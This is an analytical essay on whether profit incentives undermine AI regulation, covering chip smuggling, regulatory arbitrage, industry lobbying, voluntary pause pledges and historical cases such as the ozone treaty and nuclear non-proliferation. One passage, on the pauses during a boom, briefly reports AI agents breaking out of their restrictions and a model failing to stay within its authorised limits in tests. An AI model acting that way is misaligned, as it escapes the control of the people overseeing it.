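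Enforcement helped raise these prices. Industry sources told Reuters that B300 servers became scarce after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. Each successful prosecution makes the remaining trade more profitable, which attracts new smugglers, but leaves buyers with fewer chips for their money. The controls work like a very high tax, which most companies can't afford but a determined government can. At November's asking price, 1,500 servers holding 12,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion, compared with about $825 million in the United States.

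The Super Micro case is the largest so far. Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers worth $2.5 billion, and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder denies the charges and a third defendant is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The same article counted 14 defendants in five American cases by December. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine more people.

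In another case, Operation Gatekeeper, American officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Fortune reported that penalties and forfeitures for illegally exporting chip technology to China totalled nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. Most of that came from Applied Materials and the design-software company Cadence, which have assets to lose.

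Chip smuggling has survived partly because, as Epoch AI notes, a dealer in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law by selling a restricted chip. If China joined a global rule and wanted it to work, its police could close the market, and smuggling would probably fall well below current estimates. But if China joined while secretly wanting the chips, its government would protect the smugglers from inspectors.

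### Moving the work abroad

A company can sometimes avoid a rule legally by moving the restricted activity to another country, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the sequence in *AI regulation*. A government first regulates conduct inside its borders. A company then complies, leaves the market, or carries out the activity abroad while still serving customers at home. If the activity moves abroad, the government can either tolerate this or extend its law to foreign conduct.

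Companies that sell digital products can move cheaply because their products don't have to pass through a port. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in American copyright law. Europeans could use the resulting service, but European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning. Cloud computing raised a similar problem when an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress closed the gap in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers an American company's data wherever the server is.

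Governments may also welcome companies that are avoiding another country's rules. Lancieri and colleagues use the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies' jobs and exports gave Ireland a reason to keep both, while other EU countries bore some of the harm. Ireland also became the lead regulator for many of these companies under EU privacy law because their European headquarters were there. But other countries' regulators can jointly overrule it, and in 2023 they required it to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

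American export controls on AI chips have followed the same sequence. They applied to shipments, so Chinese companies rented restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres instead. On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

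The limit equals about 760 H100s. At full speed, that many would take more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only about 15 days to perform 10^24. The rule therefore restricts the largest training runs but leaves enough computing power for runs that the MIRI draft treaty would ban.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts buyers whose parent company is American, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States took four years to close the rental route, and Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity in the last weeks before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

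Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless consider this kind of evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. Some companies instead follow the strictest market's rules everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. When the EU required USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple adopted them worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere. Making one design was cheaper than making two, and no other government cared strongly about the old one.

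A company can't vary its share of the world's compute from market to market, as it can vary a charging port. If the EU barred any company whose share exceeded a cap, a company above the cap would have to shrink worldwide or leave the EU. Suppose the company makes a profit of 100 a year, including 20 in the EU, and obeying the cap would reduce its total profit to 70. Leaving would cost it 20 and obeying would cost it 30, so it would leave. If a coalition whose markets provided 60 of the 100 imposed the same cap, the company would obey. Regulators can therefore impose a structural rule worldwide only if a company would lose more profit by leaving their markets than by obeying.

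Apple and Meta have already withheld new AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than a Brussels effect or worldwide agreement, because governments regard AI as too important to let others set the rules.

### Getting the rule changed

Companies can also persuade the government to change a rule instead of breaking or avoiding it. Nvidia had a strong reason to try, because China had bought almost $18 billion of its H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July and later agreed to a 15 per cent share of the sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip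 Smugglers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and Trump said the sales would support American jobs and leadership. Huang has a point, since Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers tried to win customers while the two governments argued over the terms for H200 sales. But buyers would be unlikely to pay double for Nvidia's chips if Chinese ones were already close substitutes. The payments also give the American government a financial reason to approve more sales than security alone would justify. At 25 per cent, sales of $18 billion would bring in $4.5 billion.

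The reversal took effect slowly and did not last in every area. No H200s had reached China under the new policy by April 2026, though Washington later allowed limited shipments. Nvidia also lobbied unsuccessfully against the limits on remote access, The Tech Portal reported. By then officials were being criticised for failing to act on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips and denies diverting any to China.

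In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission ruled out a delay, then proposed one in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products, 2 August 2028.

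The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. They were, and it is difficult to comply with a duty before anyone has spelled out what it requires. Industry had also been arguing that strict rules would make Europe lose the AI race. Lancieri and colleagues note that a 2024 report for the Commission's president had already criticised the Act as too complex and restrictive. Legislators did not simply give way, as the amendment also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But a company whose revenue doubles every six months will have more than six times the revenue after a 16-month delay, and so more money to lobby for further changes.

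NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two political networks that American companies and investors helped fund in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support light national regulation. Public First, which is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million to support stricter rules.

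Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many had safe seats. Only 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. The clearest contest between the two groups was a New York primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. But in South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost a normally safe seat.

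Public opinion limited the political influence the industry could buy. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in general-election races. Only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept. But the main effect of such money may not show up in election results. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to propose a bill, and nobody can count those decisions.

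### A promise to pause

A company can also abandon a rule it wrote for itself because its competitors have no such rule. Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

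Suppose five equal developers each create a 2 per cent risk of disaster a year, for a total of about 10 per cent. If one stops and its customers wait, the total drops to about 8 per cent. If its customers move to the other four, and risk grows with use, the total stays at about 10 per cent and the most careful company has lost its business. Anthropic's argument is sound in the second case, and it also serves the company's commercial interests.

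But the new condition is very weak, because only one company can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would, even though that is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. A law that bound all five would avoid this problem, so a company might sincerely support a legal duty after abandoning a voluntary one.

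### Pauses while revenue rose

Yet later in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work that could have made them money. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused more training in September, as described earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in November announced the six-week delay to its next model.

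These pauses came during a boom. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in another report the month before. All these figures come from unnamed sources. Revenue could keep rising during a pause because the companies were still selling their existing models, but a pause reduces revenue later, when the next model is late. If a company's revenue doubles every six months, a six-week delay could leave it earning about 15 per cent less at each later date, by the same method used earlier for a one-month delay.

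Commercial self-interest and concern about harm could each explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents in which its agents broke out of their restrictions. After those incidents, the company had lawsuits, official inquiries and nervous customers to worry about, and a model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell. But developers also learn about dangers from incidents, so a company concerned about harm would pause at the same point.

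The companies' support for regulation is a slightly better test. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, while Brockman was funding a network that wants light national regulation. The two positions are compatible if the aim is one mild national law in place of many stricter state laws. Anthropic's position is harder to explain by self-interest. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. The law fines only large developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares its smallest competitors. But Anthropic already did much of what the law requires, so it had to change little to comply, and supporting the law improved its reputation.

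Concern about harm probably influenced both companies, because six weeks is a long delay to accept just for good publicity. But a regulator can't rely on that concern for long. Every pause so far has lasted only weeks, and Anthropic weakened its promise before anyone had asked it to pause for longer.

### Who profits from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the American board that licensed airlines had not allowed a new major carrier since it was created in 1938. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rule or regulator meant to restrain it.

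Capture works because the gains go to a few and the losses are spread among many. In the earlier merger example, a sole licensed seller earns 1,600 and its customers lose 2,400 compared with a competitive market. If there are a million customers, each loses 0.0024. The seller would pay up to 1,600 to keep its licence, but few customers would find it worthwhile to write a letter opposing it.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such a rule can win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their lawful competitors for a day. A licensing law for advanced AI could similarly unite safety campaigners with companies that expect to receive the licences. The campaigners might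 be right about the danger, but they would have to watch how those companies wrote the details. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises governments to avoid creating any regulator that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

Rich companies therefore tend to end up defending centralising rules and opposing dispersal rules. An ownership cap, for example, takes profit from the largest companies, which know what they would lose. Many of its benefits go to customers, who each gain a little, and to competitors that don't exist yet and so can't lobby.

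This advantage depends on who gets the licence, and the single licence holder becomes a rich defender only after it has won. If five developers earn 400 a year each and a treaty will give a single licence worth 1,600 to one of them at random, each can expect only 320, so all five would oppose it. They would oppose a publicly owned project even more strongly, because it would leave them with nothing. Before a monopoly exists, companies are more likely to support a licence that all the current leaders can get and newcomers cannot.

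A cap can also have wealthy supporters. If nobody may own more than 10 per cent of the world's compute, a company with 9 per cent would gain customers when the government broke up a rival with 30 per cent. The company would support the cap until it reached the limit itself.

Makers of open-weight models have the most direct reason to resist licensing, since they can't control who runs a model after releasing it. Nvidia is a powerful ally, and Fist and colleagues mention that it led a public letter supporting open-weight models for the sake of open science. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want many developers, because if only one licensed project could train advanced models, that single large customer could bargain down its prices. A law that reserved such training for OpenAI or Anthropic would face opposition from Nvidia, which has more revenue than either company.

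## Past attempts to restrain profitable technologies and industries

American controls on AI chips are four years old, so it is too early to tell whether profit incentives will undermine them in the long run. Some older rules have had decades to succeed or fail, but people who have studied them disagree about what to conclude.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to stop AI from causing explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in one year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year expands tenfold in under nine years, compared with 78 years at 3 per cent. A rule that prevented this would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, while governments and companies had enormous incentives to remove it. It would also get harder to enforce as training became cheaper.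 The human brain achieves human-level ability with only the energy and data one person uses, so regulators might eventually have to look for very small projects. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, called full automation inevitable. They pointed out that inventors often reach the same result independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process for smelting aluminium. They argued that governments can restrain a technology that has cheap substitutes, but not one that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a start-up that Besiroglu co-founded, and ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize aims at the "full automation of all work",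 according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace suspected that people treat economic pressure as unlimited when it is often quite weak.

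Her examples share a limitation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examined three cases in detail and found it unclear who could have collected the benefits. For example, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1–10 trillion a year, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. A technology that would make everyone slightly richer may attract much less investment than one that would make its owner rich.

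Drago replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He accepted that substitutes matter but argued that people can create them, as governments did when they subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with coal. He also thought Mechanize's argument was impossible to disprove, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. Drago also runs a company, Workshop Labs, and wants talented engineers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

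The claim of inevitability also assumes that countries will remain as bad at coordinating as they are now. If they coordinated better, they could refuse technologies that none of them could refuse alone.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, their argument doesn't rule out every structural rule, because they accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't forgo. An ownership cap could survive full automation because it doesn't require anyone to forgo AI. A licensed monopoly is more vulnerable because it requires everyone except the licence holder to forgo the technology.

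### Britain's ban on exporting machines

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop its new techniques from spreading abroad. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counted ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. These laws were centralising in a sense, because they aimed to keep a capability within one country.

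The penalties were severe. Anyone who recruited British workers for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, according to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023). A machine exporter could lose the machine, pay £200 and go to prison for a year. According to a notice in The Gazette, the government also paid for detection by giving officers who seized illegal tools half the proceeds of their sale, and a captain who knowingly carried such tools forfeited £100.

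Detection was still poor. Smugglers shipped machines in parts or under false descriptions, and nobody could stop a drawing from leaving the country. Skilled mechanics were hard to tell apart from other passengers at a harbour. According to an 1843 entry in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a customs officer told Parliament in 1824 that people evaded the law in numberless instances, and said 17 years later that his opinion had not changed.

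Smugglers could insure their cargo. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in a text that HackerNoon reprints, gave the rate for prohibited machinery as 30 to 40 per cent of its value. Insurers who charged 35 per cent and stayed in business can't have expected to lose much more than a third of the machines. At that rate, a smuggler who bought a machine for £100 made money if it sold abroad for more than £135 plus freight. The ban therefore acted like a tax on exporting machines, much as export controls have raised the cost of AI chips for Chinese buyers.

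Customs officers could not seize the knowledge that emigrating workers took with them. In 1817 the French engineer Georges Dufaud toured a Welsh ironworks, when British iron-making was about 35 years ahead of French. From 1820 some fifty British workers joined him at Fourchambault, though the ban on emigration remained in force until 1824. By the mid-1840s, his company was the fifth-largest iron producer in France. Foreign governments encouraged skilled workers to emigrate. According to Jeremy, Pennsylvania awarded £100 to a builder of textile machinery in 1788, and Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading about the reward in a newspaper. He later helped found the American cotton industry.

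According to Bensimon, Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* found that the Board of Trade made limited efforts to enforce Britain's ban on exporting machinery until about 1807 and then gave up. From 1825 exporters could apply for licences, and the Board refused only about a tenth of the 2,098 applications they made over the next 18 years. Textile manufacturers had defended the ban because it kept their machines from foreign competitors, but by the early 1840s many had come to support free trade. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

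Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. Britain certainly failed to keep the technology to itself, but it is harder to judge whether the ban caused any delay. Belgium began to industrialise by the 1820s, France after 1830 and Germany after 1850. In 1860 Britain had 2 per cent of the world's people and still had 40 to 45 per cent of the world's modern industrial capacity, but war, coal and capital could explain that lead without the ban.

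### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam when scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to end production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and use of the chemicals it originally covered has fallen by about 99 per cent.

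Obeying the Montreal Protocol was cheap compared with the damage it prevented. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited official estimates that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been nearly $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost. The gain from violation (G) was therefore negative for the country as a whole. A manufacturer might still have profited from cheating, but the government of the world's largest economy had no economic reason to help it.

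Companies found substitutes for CFCs sooner than many had expected. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed early controls but promised in 1988 to stop production. It expected to sell the replacements at higher prices, which made it a useful ally for environmentalists.

Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and have received more than $4 billion from a common fund. Nordhaus later proposed a similar trade penalty for climate policy, in which members of a "climate club" would charge tariffs on imports from non-members.

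The worst known violation of the Montreal Protocol came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, had been about 13,000 tonnes higher since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 world emissions were back to roughly their level before the rise.

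Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol eventually worked, but violators had about five years before anyone announced the discovery of their emissions. The delay was tolerable because the extra emissions were only about 1 per cent of the world's annual CFC production before 1987. Violations were also easier to detect than they would be for AI, because gas from a hidden factory spreads through the atmosphere to distant measuring stations, while a hidden training run leaves no such trace.

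### Nuclear weapons and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for a world monopoly on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, including uranium mining and enrichment, and would license and inspect other atomic energy activities.

Baruch drew on a report in which a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal explained why ownership would help inspectors. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to work out its owner's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully own such a plant, any national one would be a violation. A licensed AI project would give inspectors the same advantage, because they would have to find unlicensed clusters but not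 decide whether each was training something dangerous.

The Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed over who would give up their advantage first. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and it proposed to keep its weapons until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed before it accepted controls, and it refused to give up its veto over punishments. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States and China would face the same problem if they tried to merge their most advanced AI projects. The leader would not want to share its models before controls worked, and the follower would not accept controls that kept it behind.

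The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the others promised not to build any and received help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The number of warheads in the world has dropped from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

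A nuclear bomb requires scarce material and large plants, so a weapons programme is difficult but not impossible to hide. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had visited only the sites that Iraq declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them.

Sanctions have worked best against countries that relied on the United States. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its support. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that such threats deter dependent countries before they start, so the sanctions actually imposed mostly fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has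 tested six bombs despite sanctions. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on both for their 1998 tests, then lifted most of the sanctions within a few years, when it wanted their cooperation for other reasons.

Several countries built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Barnett and colleagues treat as evidence that countries can't give up a technology with no substitute. But many more countries could have built them and did not. Some of those, such as Germany and Japan, had a partial substitute in an American promise to defend them. A similar promise might persuade a country to give up its own advanced AI, if it believed its protector would share the benefits and keep its word.

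### Nuclear power

Several democracies have restricted nuclear power for decades without much difficulty. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country closed its reactors. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to close its reactors too, and it shut down the last one in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight there made plants ten times as expensive to build.

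AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries have lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year through these restrictions, as well as 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year to air pollution from coal. The United States might save tens of billions of dollars a year by switching from coal to nuclear power. A saving of $30 billion would be 0.1 per cent of its roughly $30 trillion economy, too little for the country to fall behind its rivals by forgoing it.

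Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and a company that built one without a licence couldn't have sold its electricity. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, and Italy could import power from its neighbours. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to people it saved from lung disease, and they didn't know they were the ones who would benefit.

AI Impacts notes two further reasons why the restrictions lasted. First, regulators take the blame if they approve a plant that fails but get little credit for one that runs safely, which gives them a strong reason to be strict. Second, the restrictions slowed progress in making plants cheaper. Each doubling of capacity had reduced costs by a roughly constant fraction until about 1970, when public opposition and new rules began to limit construction. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers had less chance to reduce costs further,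 so there was less incentive to build more plants.

An AI rule could have a similar effect if it kept developers from gaining experience with a dangerous kind of model. But a ban on dangerous AI models has to apply in other countries too, whereas Italy could ban nuclear power while France kept its reactors.

### The break-up of AT&T

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Competitors helped to end this arrangement by copying its service. In 1969 the regulator let a small company, MCI, carry calls between Chicago and St Louis by microwave tower, and MCI showed that an entrant could undercut AT&T on busy routes without laying cables across the country.

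The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and in 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies. On 1 January 1984 these became seven independent regional companies, while AT&T kept the long-distance business. AT&T had employed about a million people before the break-up, which made it one of the largest structural changes any court has supervised. Competition in long-distance calls then grew, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to little more than half by the mid-1990s.

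The separated companies then began to merge. Congress replaced the court's supervision with a new law in 1996, and regulators approved one deal after another. One of the seven, Southwestern Bell, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. In 2006 it announced that it would also buy BellSouth, another of the seven, and expected the deal to save more than $3 billion a year by 2010. By the end of 2006, the new AT&T owned four of the original seven, Verizon owned two, and Qwest owned the last.

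Mobile phones, cable companies and the internet had brought new competition by then, so the old monopoly did not return. But a dispersal rule can end without anyone breaking it, as it did here. The mergers were public, and regulators had the power to stop them. Combining the companies was still profitable 22 years after the break-up, while the government had become less interested in keeping them apart. An ownership cap could prevent this only if later governments kept it in force.

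### Comparing the five cases

| | Machinery ban | Ozone treaty | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | AT&T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from violation** | Large for rival countries | Small | Very large, mainly military | About 0.1% of US income | Over $3bn a year from one merger |
| **Who receives it** | Smugglers, workers, foreign industry | Chemical and foam makers | The state with the bomb | Utilities and the public | The merged company |
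| **Detection** | Hard | Possible from the air, but slow | Hard at secret sites | Very easy | Very easy |
| **Substitutes** | Few | Cheap | Alliances, for some states | Coal, gas, imports | Contracts between separate firms |
| **Number of actors** | Thousands | Few producers, many users | Dozens of states | Few utilities in each country | One company, then eight |
| **Sanctions** | Severe but rarely imposed | Trade bans, loss of aid | Sanctions, loss of allies, attack | Refusal of a licence | Court supervision until 1996 |
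| **Result** | Failed | Succeeded after a serious breach | Partly succeeded | Succeeded where voters wanted it | Lasted about 20 years |

The ozone treaty and the limits on nuclear power restrained technologies that had substitutes, and violators stood to gain only modestly, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. Easy detection also helped, but the AT&T mergers show that it isn't enough. The machinery ban failed despite severe penalties, because smugglers were hard to catch and officials had stopped trying.

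The non-proliferation treaty is the best evidence that a rule can restrain a technology that offers very large gains. Its enforcers had scarce materials to track and relatively few states to watch. The two superpowers agreed on it even during the Cold War, because each new nuclear state would have reduced their power. This suggests another condition for restraint, that the enforcer continues to benefit from the rule. British officials and American telecoms regulators had less and less reason to keep their rules, whereas the United States has nearly always wanted fewer nuclear powers.

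Five cases can't prove any of this. Even if each of the six conditions in the table could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has only five cases. Choosing other cases would change the impression. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners wanted it badly. By Barnett and colleagues' account, American controls on strong encryption collapsed within about five years in the 1990s. People are also tempted to call a gain small after a rule has succeeded, which is Drago's complaint about Mechanize.

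### How an automated economy compares

AI chips resemble uranium and CFCs because a few factories make them and a government can count them. Only a few developers build the most advanced AI, too. In these respects, enforcing a rule on AI would be more like enforcing the successful treaties than policing British harbours.

AI models and methods are more like the drawings and mechanics that left Britain. Engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and a foreign government can offer far more than £100 for it. AI Impacts also expects companies to profit more easily from AI than from nuclear power. A company that trains an unlicensed model can sell the model's services directly, so the gain would go to the violator rather than to the public at large.

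Whether substitutes exist depends on the user. A business that can't have the newest model can probably manage with last year's, but an army whose rival has the newest one may not feel safe with anything less. Drago's point about renewable energy suggests that a government licensing a single project could reduce demand for illegal suppliers by subsidising safe services built on the project's models.

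AI Impacts points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. A single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so a monopoly on dangerous models could fail completely if it were breached as much as the ozone treaty was between 2012 and 2018.

None of the five rules was meant to restrain a technology that could multiply a country's output tenfold within a decade or so. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the nearest comparisons were the arrival of farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, but both changed the world much more slowly. At 2 per cent a year, a good growth rate for the early nineteenth century, an economy takes 116 years to grow tenfold.

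They used a simple model to show how large the effect of AI might be. Production consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI takes over all but a fraction *f* of them at almost no cost. People then move to the remaining tasks, and output is multiplied by

*f*^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. With ρ = −1 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises by a factor of 0.1^(−2), or 100. In the most extreme case, where output depends entirely on the scarcest task, the factor is 1/*f*.

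A government could keep *f* high by law, for example by requiring human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts. The table applies the formula to such rules.

| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output, ρ = −1 | Rise in output, most extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold |

A country that reserved half of all tasks for people would end up with a twenty-fifth of the output of a neighbour that reserved a tenth, or a fifth in the most extreme case. Restricting nuclear power has a trivial cost by comparison. But the model assumes practically unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu considered the argument one of their less robust ones. They also accepted that output could rise slowly enough to avoid explosive growth.

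A country gives up much less with a structural rule than with a ban on automation, because its economy still automates under different owners. Suppose automation raises output tenfold and an ownership cap reduces that output by a tenth. The annual loss would equal today's entire output, and companies would have that much to gain by getting rid of the cap. But the country would still produce nine times as much as it does now. Unless it had a hostile neighbour, it might well accept the loss, as Italy accepted more expensive electricity.
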